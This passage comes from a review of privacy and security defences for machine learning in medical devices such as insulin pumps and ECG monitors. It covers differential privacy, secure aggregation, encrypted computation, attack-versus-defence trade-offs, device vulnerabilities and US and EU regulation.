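|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify CT, magnetic resonance and ultrasound images | 1.3 million images | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| Find skin lesions that need immediate treatment | 10,015 photographs | 15.6% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Outline the liver | 131 CT scans | 42.8% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
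| Outline liver tumours | The same 131 scans | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 28.4% |

Strong privacy did little harm to the results with more than a million images but ruined them with 131. One reason is that each record in a small dataset is used in a larger share of the training steps, so the program must add more noise to reach the same ε.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the images. In their attack, a dishonest server coordinates training between hospitals and can choose the network and set the batch size to one. The attack recovered every image when training used no privacy noise, but with noise it recovered none at any ε in the table, even 10⁹. It succeeded only at far higher values, such as an ε of 10¹⁵, where it recovered 39% of the CT scans with an error of at most 10%.

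Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy, since even a huge ε reduces accuracy very little and still stops this attack. They consider membership inference much less important because the attacker must already have the patient's record. This argument is less convincing when membership itself reveals a diagnosis, as in the addiction treatment example. They also warn that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limit, which is 74% of the liver scans at an ε of 20.

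Akyol and colleagues tested private training on heart signals. Ten simulated hospitals jointly trained a model to reconstruct normal 12-lead ECGs, so that poor reconstruction would flag abnormal ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for two types of network.

| ε | Variational autoencoder | Convolutional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 8 | 0.633 | 0.616 |
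| 24 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| No privacy noise | 0.741 | 0.731 |

The identical scores at ε = 1 and 4 suggest that both networks had stopped learning anything specific. Akyol and colleagues explain that with this much noise, a network reconstructs roughly the average ECG whatever its input. They recommend ε = 4 for clinical use, but the table shows no advantage over ε = 1, which has the same score and a much stronger privacy guarantee. At the chosen alarm threshold, the variational autoencoder found only 8.6% of abnormal recordings without privacy noise and 7.3% at ε = 4, so it would be of little use to a clinic either way.

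The guarantee covers a single recording. This matters little here, because the collection has 21,799 recordings from 18,885 patients, but it would matter for a wearable that records all day. The researchers didn't attack their models, so they measured how much the guarantee reduced performance but not how much leakage it prevented. They cite an earlier study that reached about 0.81 with differential privacy by training a model on diagnoses from 1.56 million ECGs, which again suggests that private training needs a lot of data.

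Some developers accept a weak privacy guarantee to avoid such losses. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) uses an ε of about 13.4 to keep its model clinically useful. At that value, e^ε is about 660,000, so the bound on membership inference is practically meaningless.

### Which patients lose accuracy

Small groups tend to lose the most accuracy, which *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) attributes to their sample size. Suppose a hospital publishes an average heart rate and assumes that every patient's rate lies between 40 and 200 beats per minute. Changing one patient's value can shift the average of n patients by at most 160/n, and at ε = 1 the noise has to be about that large. The noise is then about 0.016 beats per minute for 10,000 patients, 1.6 for 100, and 16 for 10.

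Clipping makes the problem worse in DP-SGD. A model trained on few patients with a rare condition makes large errors on them, and large errors tend to produce long gradients. Clipping shortens these gradients, so the model learns more slowly from the patients for whom it is least accurate. The patients most exposed to membership inference may therefore lose the most accuracy when the model is protected against it.

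*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites several studies in which DP-SGD widened differences in accuracy between groups. In *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025), a study on predicting high blood pressure, a low ε reduced performance more for people without the condition than for those with it. The loss can therefore also appear as false alarms among healthy people.

There is little medical evidence on how differential privacy affects different patient groups. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found that most studies of fairness test only one value of ε, so they can't show how the gap between groups grows as privacy becomes stronger. Most also compare just two groups at a time, such as men and women, and miss combinations such as older women.

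Akyol and colleagues report that privacy noise did not seriously harm the model's performance on any of four groups of heart conditions, but their figures are hard to reconcile. The area under the curve was between 0.45 and 0.50 for each group, slightly worse than chance. The overall figure should be roughly the average of the four, yet without privacy noise it was above 0.73. The group results therefore can't show whether the noise reduced performance more for some patients than for others.

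Sana (2026), in *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection*, tries to reduce the loss in performance by adjusting the noise to the mix of falls and ordinary movements in each batch. This raised the F1 score by 3.3 to 8.5% over standard DP-SGD on three motion datasets. However, the amount of noise now depends on the private labels and could reveal something about them. Standard privacy accounting doesn't cover this, so the method needs its own proof. The guarantee also covers single samples rather than everything a person contributed, and the datasets contain only 17 to 57 people, each with many samples.

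### Secure aggregation

When hospitals train a model together, secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of their updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the secret numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates. If hospitals A, B and C have updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the server learns only that the total is 3.0.

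| Hospital | Update | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | – | +7 | +3 | 10.9 |
| B | 1.0 | −7 | – | +2 | −4.0 |
| C | 1.1 | −3 | −2 | – | −3.9 |

The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 3.0. Real systems use numbers that wrap around within a fixed range, so a masked update on its own reveals nothing. They also split the secrets among the participants, so the others can still complete the sum if one hospital loses its connection.

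This stops a curious server or eavesdropper from reconstructing a patient's data from one hospital's update. But if hospitals A and B work with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the total and recover C's. The finished model also remains open to membership inference. In addition, the server can no longer compare updates to find a poisoned one.

Secure aggregation reduces the noise that hospitals need to add for differential privacy. If the server can see every update, each hospital has to add enough noise to protect its own patients. If the server sees only the sum, ten hospitals can each add a tenth of the variance, which makes the noise in the total about 3.2 times smaller. This assumes that they all add their share and don't reveal it to the server. Akyol and colleagues didn't use secure aggregation but suggest adding it, which might recover some of the accuracy their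 models lost.

### Computing on encrypted data

Encryption normally protects data only in storage and transit, because a server must decrypt them before using them. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on data that remain encrypted. A phone could encrypt a patient's glucose readings, a cloud model could calculate an encrypted prediction, and only the phone could decrypt it. *Trustworthy machine learning in the context of security and privacy* (Upreti, Lind and colleagues, 2024) lists homomorphic encryption among the most popular privacy techniques.

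This hides the readings and the prediction from the cloud company and from anyone who breaks into its server. It doesn't change what the model has memorised, so a user who receives decrypted answers can still try membership inference. It also doesn't show whether the readings were genuine before the phone encrypted them.

Speed is the main obstacle to computing on encrypted data. Rodríguez and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which training on encrypted data was four to five orders of magnitude slower than normal training. At that rate, an hour of normal training would take between 14 months and 11 years. Newer methods may be faster, and a single prediction needs far less computation than training. Neural networks also use nonlinear functions that encrypted arithmetic can only approximate. A closer approximation keeps the model more accurate but slows the calculation.

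### Processing on the device

A device that runs the model locally doesn't have to send readings to a server. Akyol and colleagues compressed an ECG model to 2.76 megabytes by storing its weights as 8-bit numbers. The compressed model processed a ten-second recording in 14 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. Compression lowered the area under the curve only from 0.788 to 0.787, though this version of the model had no privacy noise.

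Processing readings on the device prevents eavesdropping on the raw data and keeps it out of a central store that someone could break into. The patient loses this protection if the device later uploads the readings for retraining. An attacker who buys the device may also be able to extract the model and attack it with full knowledge of its weights.

If readings have to leave a device, the device can make them noisier first. *E-MagDiP* (2026) treats the server as untrustworthy and applies differential privacy in the hardware of a headset that records brain activity. An earlier system, Serandip, changed the settings of motion and temperature sensors so that their own noise protected the readings, but the headset's natural noise was too weak for this. Making each person's signal noisier is better suited to statistics about many people, where the noise averages out, than to diagnosis, where the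 doctor or model needs that person's signal.

Other methods try to remove only the information that identifies someone. *C-AAE* (2025) compresses motion data to hide who is moving while still showing what they are doing. It cites an earlier method with differential privacy that made people harder to identify but recognised activities too poorly for practical use.

Rohanian and colleagues trained their COVID-19 model alongside other networks that learned to predict each patient's age, sex and ethnicity from its hidden layer. The training objective rewarded the model for detecting the disease and penalised it when those predictions were correct. The method is designed to protect these three traits and doesn't hide whether a patient was in the training data. There is also no proof that it protects the traits against every attack, so a stronger attacker might still recover one that the training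 networks couldn't.

### Coarser outputs

A manufacturer can also return less information, such as "atrial fibrillation" instead of "atrial fibrillation, 97.3%". This blocks the standard form of LiRA, which needs the exact confidence. Withholding embeddings blocks attacks that compare them. But the simple attack that treats every correct diagnosis as a sign of membership still works to some extent if the model is overfitted.

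Returning only one number per window didn't reliably stop the attacks by Wang and colleagues. Limiting the number of queries makes it harder to combine evidence from many windows, but a heart monitor has to process new windows all day. Removing confidence scores would also prevent a doctor from seeing whether a diagnosis had a score of 97% or 55%.

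## Combining the defences in a medical device

Each defence protects only part of the chain from glucose sensor to insulin pump, so a manufacturer has to combine several. The table rates eight defences against six attacks. "Stops" means the attack fails if the defence works as designed, "reduces" means the attack becomes harder or does less harm, and "misses" means the defence has little or no effect.

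| Defence | False signal at the sensor | False readings on the link | Old readings on the link | Computed perturbation | False training records | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Reduces | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Message authentication with freshness | Misses | Stops | Stops | Stops on the link | Reduces | Misses |
| Detector that compares readings | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Misses |
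| Adversarial training | Misses | Misses | Misses | Reduces | Misses | Can worsen |
| Robust fitting | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Reduces | Misses |
| Differential privacy | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Reduces | Reduces |
| Secure aggregation | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Can worsen | Reduces for shared updates |
| Dose limits in the pump | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Misses |

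Suppose a patient's glucose is 75 mg/dL and an attacker wants the system to read 190, as in the earlier dosing example. Authentication detects a value changed on the Bluetooth link, but if the measurement is manipulated at the sensor, the sensor sends 190 with a valid tag. A detector may flag a sudden jump of 115 mg/dL, but could easily miss the same rise spread over an hour and a half.

Detectors and dose limits both help against all five attacks that aim to cause a wrong dose. Dose limits restrict the harm even when detectors miss the attack, but they don't make the patient safe. In this example, a limit of 1 unit would halve the false dose of 2 units, but the patient's glucose would still fall to about 35 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. A limit that strict would also block the 5 units needed for a 50-gram meal.

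*Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices* likewise notes that authenticated commands can still harm the patient if an attacker has obtained the keys, so it adds a safety layer based on the command's expected effect on the body. The paper also tests an ECG classifier whose accuracy fell from 95.8% to between 32% and 52% when simulated attacks disturbed the signal's timing or erased parts of it. A denoising network raised accuracy to between 91.5% and 94.1%, but the signals came from only four recordings.

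### Defences that work against each other

Adversarial training can make a model reveal more about its training data. The model learns the right answer for each training record and for small variations of it, so each record may influence the model more. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences on images and found that they increased the advantage of membership inference over random guessing by up to 4.5 times.

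Later work suggests this isn't inevitable. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between Membership Privacy and Adversarially Robust Learning*, found that the effect depends on the amount of training data, and that in some settings the ordinary model overfits more than the robust one.

Private training may in turn weaken robustness. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) found that image classifiers trained with DP-SGD were easier to mislead than ordinary ones. However, *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Zhang and Bu) found that, with well-chosen settings, some private models were more robust than ordinary ones. All four studies relied mainly on images, so a manufacturer would have to measure both leakage and robustness on its own glucose or ECG model.

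Secure aggregation conflicts more directly with poisoning checks, because a server that sees only the sum of the updates can't check each hospital's update. *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* proposes a defence that needs the individual updates, since it gives each hospital a trust score based on features of its gradient. In a severe test on 436 brain scan sessions, where 40% of the participants were malicious and some multiplied their updates by 30, the shared model still reached an accuracy of about 68%, compared with about 52% for always guessing the most common class.

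Cryptography offers a partial solution. *RoFL* (2023), by Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, lets each participant prove that its hidden update is no larger than an agreed limit. In the earlier example with four hospitals, such a limit could exclude an update of 50, but not a harmful update of 3 if honest hospitals sometimes send updates that large.

Other defences support each other. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the model, whether the record comes from a patient or an attacker. Leaving aside δ, k false records can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, ten false records can make a harmful model at most about 2.7 times as likely. For 100 false records, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee offers no useful protection against the 100 to 500 records that Abtahi and colleagues consider sufficient for an attack.

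A detector can also create a privacy risk. A digital twin stores one patient's normal pattern, so anyone who extracts it from the device learns about that patient. The manufacturer has to protect the detector as carefully as the readings.

### A framework tested against gradient noise, replay and random noise

Few medical studies test one system against several of these attacks. *Hybrid deep learning-enabled framework for enhancing security, data integrity, and operational performance* (Naik, Surendranath and colleagues, 2025) combines three neural networks for ECG, blood oxygen and temperature signals. It uses a convolutional network to detect local irregularities, a recurrent network to track changes over time, and a variational autoencoder to reconstruct the signal, because poor reconstruction suggests tampering.

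A controller then calculates a trust score for each sensor device:

T = 1 − (αA + β(1 − C) + γR)

A is the share of the device's readings flagged as abnormal, C is the networks' confidence and R is the reconstruction error. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The controller averages each new score with earlier ones, so a single bad reading doesn't exclude a device. A device with a score above 0.7 has full access. The controller quarantines a device with a score below 0.4 and ignores its readings for a set number of minutes.

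The table shows how the framework performed under three attacks. AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

| Attack | AUC | Fall in trust score | Reduction in false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.6% | 68.3% |
| Replay | 0.87 | 6.2% | 72.5% |
| Gaussian (random) noise, σ = 0.05 | 0.89 | 3.2% | 61.4% |

Naik and colleagues write that the framework "entirely neutralized" replay attacks, but the table contradicts this. The AUC of 0.87, the worst of the three, means that a replayed signal looks less suspicious than a clean one 13% of the time. A 72.5% reduction in false acceptances leaves more than a quarter of them. The description of the test omits how old the recordings were and whether they came from the same patient, and these details largely determine how hard a replay is to detect.

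The fall in trust is also too small to explain the reduction in false acceptances. An undisturbed device's score settles above 0.9, so a fall of 6.2% leaves it at about 0.84, well within the range for full access. If at least 72.5% of the replays had lowered a device's score from 0.9 to below 0.7, the average fall would have been at least 16%. Perhaps the researchers measured the fall after only a few updates, before the moving average had fully adjusted.

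They also interpret small falls in trust as evidence of stability. That makes sense for harmless noise, which shouldn't exclude a working sensor, but in an attack a small fall means the controller hardly reacted.

The other two tests were fairly mild. The gradient attack took a single step, and the paper reports no test with projected gradient descent or with an attacker who also tries to keep the trust score high. The networks had trained on random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, four times the level in the noise test if both use the same scale. In a separate analysis, detection accuracy fell by 5 to 7% when the signal-to-noise ratio dropped below 15 dB.

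Other inconsistencies make the framework hard to evaluate. The complete system has an F1 score of 93.8% in one comparison and 89.7% in another. The paper also gives a second trust formula that adds up signs of abnormality without subtracting them from 1, so a device that behaved more abnormally would receive a higher trust score. Removing the autoencoder lowered F1 from 93.8% to 84.1%, more than removing any other part. This suggests the autoencoder's reconstruction contributes a good deal to detecting artificial tampering, but it doesn't show that the combined system would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

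*A Blockchain-Enabled Federated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Secure Wearable Biosensor-Based Health Monitoring* simulates a similar range of attacks but uses a simpler defence against replay. The defence checks a message's hash (a digital fingerprint), timestamp and transaction number, and it flagged the replay in the test. These checks are better suited to detecting replayed messages than a network that has to recognise old but genuine heartbeats. In the same simulation, mislabelling 10% of the training data lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points.

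### False alarms

Detectors add alarms to wards where, according to the studies that Boulanger cites, most arrhythmia alarms are already false. At the rate calculated earlier, the detector that compares ECG with blood pressure would add nearly 22,000 false alarms a day on a 20-patient ward.

Attackers can also produce alarms on purpose. In the blockchain simulation, 200 fake alerts lowered precision only from 99.93% to 93.52%, which implies that there were about 2,900 genuine alerts. On a ward with 50 genuine alerts, the same number of fake alerts would reduce precision to at most 20%.

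A system can react to a suspicious reading without sounding an alarm. It could wait for the next reading, compare the reading with another sensor's, or request a finger-prick test before giving a large dose. Staff would then hear an alarm only if the doubt remained or the patient needed treatment immediately. However, each step delays the response to a real emergency.

A defence can also wrongly refuse a genuine device, as happened in 3.6% of all access decisions in the tests by Naik and colleagues. Their system makes a prediction every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day, so at this rate it would make about 620 wrong refusals a day. A glucose monitor with one reading every five minutes would have about 10 a day, and some may coincide with low glucose, when the patient most needs the reading. These refusals cast doubt on the claim by Naik and colleagues that a rate below 4% guarantees that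 life-critical devices keep working.

### Battery life and delay

The more often a device measures, the less computation its battery allows for each measurement. Naik and colleagues report that one run of their system on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for machine learning, took 159 milliseconds and used 1.12 joules. An ordinary coin cell stores about 2,400 joules. Powering nothing else, the cell would last about three hours at one run every five seconds, or about a week at one run every five minutes. This is why a small heart patch can't simply run the same software as a bedside computer, though a purpose-built chip would use less energy.

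The system can also send part of the calculation to a nearby computer. On a Raspberry Pi, this reduced the delay from 284 to 117 milliseconds and the energy per run from 1.52 to 0.78 joules. The monitor then depends on a second machine and a second connection, which both need protection. These figures are only a rough guide, because another test in the same paper found a delay of 164 milliseconds for the Raspberry Pi alone, rather than 284.

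A delay of a fraction of a second makes no difference to an insulin dose based on readings five minutes apart. Waiting for several suspicious readings in a row matters much more, because three glucose readings span 10 minutes and a pump may deliver a harmful dose in that time. For an ECG, the framework's rule that an abnormality must last at least three seconds could delay an alarm about a dangerous rhythm, and it would miss a shorter attack.

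### What to do when the system rejects a reading

A device that rejects false data still needs a fallback. For an insulin pump, temporarily withholding extra insulin is usually safer than acting on a doubtful high reading, because an overdose is the more urgent danger. The pump could continue the background rate set by the patient's doctor, give no automatic corrections, and prompt the patient to take a finger-prick measurement.

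This fallback isn't safe in every situation. If glucose is already low, even the background rate may be too much. If the patient has just eaten, withholding insulin lets glucose rise. The pump's response should also depend on the last trustworthy readings, recent meals and insulin that the body hasn't yet absorbed. A patient who is asleep may not respond to the request for a measurement, so the device has to remain reasonably safe without one for several hours.

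An attacker can also trigger the fallback deliberately by jamming the radio or sending messages with invalid tags. The attacker can't choose a dose this way, but can keep the pump in its limited mode all night. Authentication prevents a false reading from causing an overdose, but it doesn't prevent this loss of availability.

A heart monitor gives no treatment that it could withhold when it suspects an attack. If it ignores a quarantined electrode and stays silent, staff may assume the patient is fine. It needs to show clearly that monitoring has stopped and switch to another sensor if one is available. The monitor should also keep the rejected readings, because a doctor may later find that an apparent attack was an unusual heart rhythm.

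### How rarely researchers test defences realistically

The problems with medical experiments also appear in industry. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) reviews 50 studies of attacks and defences for machine learning in factories, power grids and similar systems. Of the 28 that studied attacks, 14 considered only a white-box attacker, six only a black-box attacker, and five only an attacker with partial knowledge. The other three covered more than one level of knowledge, and only one compared white-box and black-box attacks on the same target.

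An attacker's knowledge and constraints can greatly affect how well an attack works. In one white-box study, where the attacker knew the model's internals, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 0.03%. Another study tested attacks on an intrusion detector for a water tank controlled by real industrial equipment. The altered messages had to remain valid and keep their harmful effect. Without knowing the detector's internals, an attacker using one method evaded it with 21% of the messages that injected false data, 81% of those that misused control functions, and 100% of those that only gathered information.

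The review found even less evidence on whether the defences would run on real equipment. Only one study measured the timing of a physical effect, and none measured a defence's running time or energy use on a specified class of small device. The defences reported as most robust also tended to need the most computing power. One detector was about 96 to 97% accurate on two datasets but took 20 to 21 seconds per prediction, which is too slow for an urgent heart alarm.

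Alsaidlani and colleagues recommend that future studies report at least four results:

- the success of white-box and black-box attacks
- the loss of accuracy for a stated size of perturbation
- the computing cost on a representative small device
- the false-positive rate on clean data

Medical researchers could adopt this list, but they would also need to report the number of patients and the effect on treatment. The effect on treatment matters because, as the glucose example shows, an error of the same size can be harmless in one direction and fatal in the other.

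The review's findings on weak testing apply fairly well to medicine. None of the five detectors for body signals compared earlier was tested against an attacker who tried to evade the whole detector, and most of the defences were never run on a patient's device. Medicine may be further behind, because researchers can stage attacks on industrial test plants but cannot responsibly stage them on patients.

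The measured success rates and accuracies carry over much less well. Many of the industrial studies examined network traffic, and some used ordinary photographs. Only one dealt with false data injection as the review defines it, and its target was a power grid. A grid's readings follow known physical equations, so their plausibility is easier to check than that of readings from a patient whose response to insulin changes from day to day.

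Alsaidlani and colleagues regard white-box results as an upper limit on the danger, because outsiders rarely have access to an industrial model. But a model is easier to obtain from a product that anyone can buy than from a company's server. An attacker who extracts the model from one insulin pump or heart monitor may be able to prepare a white-box attack on everyone who uses the same version.

### Known weaknesses and known attacks

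Public records list many weaknesses in medical devices, but a weakness isn't evidence that someone has used it against a patient. In January 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about the Contec CMS8000, a vital signs monitor also sold as the Epsimed MN-120. CISA reported that the monitor's software sent patient data to a fixed internet address and contained a function that could let an outsider replace files on the device. Another flaw could let someone run their own code on it.

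The FDA said at the time that it knew of no cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths related to these flaws. It advised hospitals and patients to stop using the monitor if they relied on remote monitoring, and otherwise to disconnect it from all networks. CISA described the file function as a backdoor, but the security company Claroty later argued that it was more likely an insecure design than a deliberate backdoor, partly because the address appeared in the product's manual. The danger to patients is much the same either way. The monitor could also expose patient data without an attack, just by being connected to a network.

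A single weakness in a medical device can affect tens of thousands of people. Mitra and colleagues found a recall in the FDA's most serious class that concerned the remote controls of insulin pumps and affected more than 90,000 users. Another recall covered more than 64,000 pumps because someone nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change the insulin delivery. Both notices, like those for the Animas pump, describe what an attacker could do.

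Some recalls for false data do not involve security. An error in the Dario glucose app, which could record the same reading twice, led to a recall of 126,271 units. The model receives the same input whether a duplicate comes from a programming error or a replay. A check on message numbers could catch both, provided the error occurs after the sensor assigns the number.

Mitra and colleagues also counted more than 1,460 reports of problems with machine learning devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. The most common specific problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports. These numbers don't measure attacks, and a report alone doesn't establish that the device caused an injury. Attacks may also go unrecognised, because a successful false reading can look like an ordinary sensor fault.

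Counts of software flaws are even weaker evidence of harm. One study cited by Mitra and colleagues found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products, and methods for exploiting 160 of them were publicly available. An attacker may need to be in the same room or have a password, and the affected function may not influence treatment. Manufacturers should fix such flaws before anyone exploits them, but a count doesn't measure how often patients are attacked.

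### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the law requires some cybersecurity measures, while others are only recommended. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to new applications for "cyber devices", which broadly means devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and supply a list of its software components.

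FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how manufacturers can meet these duties, though its recommendations aren't legally binding. It covers device design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers submit before sale. The FDA issued it on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the revision aligns the guidance with the FDA's changed quality management rules.

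The FDA addressed machine learning more specifically in its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. According to Mitra and colleagues, the draft lists poisoning, evasion, model theft and data leakage among the risks, along with bias and declining performance caused by an attacker. It covers attacks that message authentication can't prevent.

Past applications contained little evidence of this kind of analysis. When Mitra and colleagues examined public summaries of AI devices in April 2025, more than 65% either didn't describe a security risk assessment or described one that the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned an assessment until 2014, but mentions have become more common since. Many of the devices predate the current law, and a manufacturer may have done an assessment without publishing it. Hallajiyan and colleagues argue that a manufacturer could be liable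 even if the false reading came from another company's sensor, because its own model made the final decision.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can involve backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, manufacturers must also guard against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. An AI system that calculates insulin doses would normally count as high-risk, because EU law requires an independent body to assess such a device before sale.

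These duties don't yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new date for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The 2028 date is a year later than the original one. The EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to consider information security when developing software.

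Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy under attack, no maximum ε and no limit on false alarms. The manufacturer has to choose and justify these values for the device. For an insulin pump, that means working out how much extra insulin a successful attack could deliver, how long the pump could run safely without trustworthy readings, and how many genuine readings it could reject before the defence endangered the patient.
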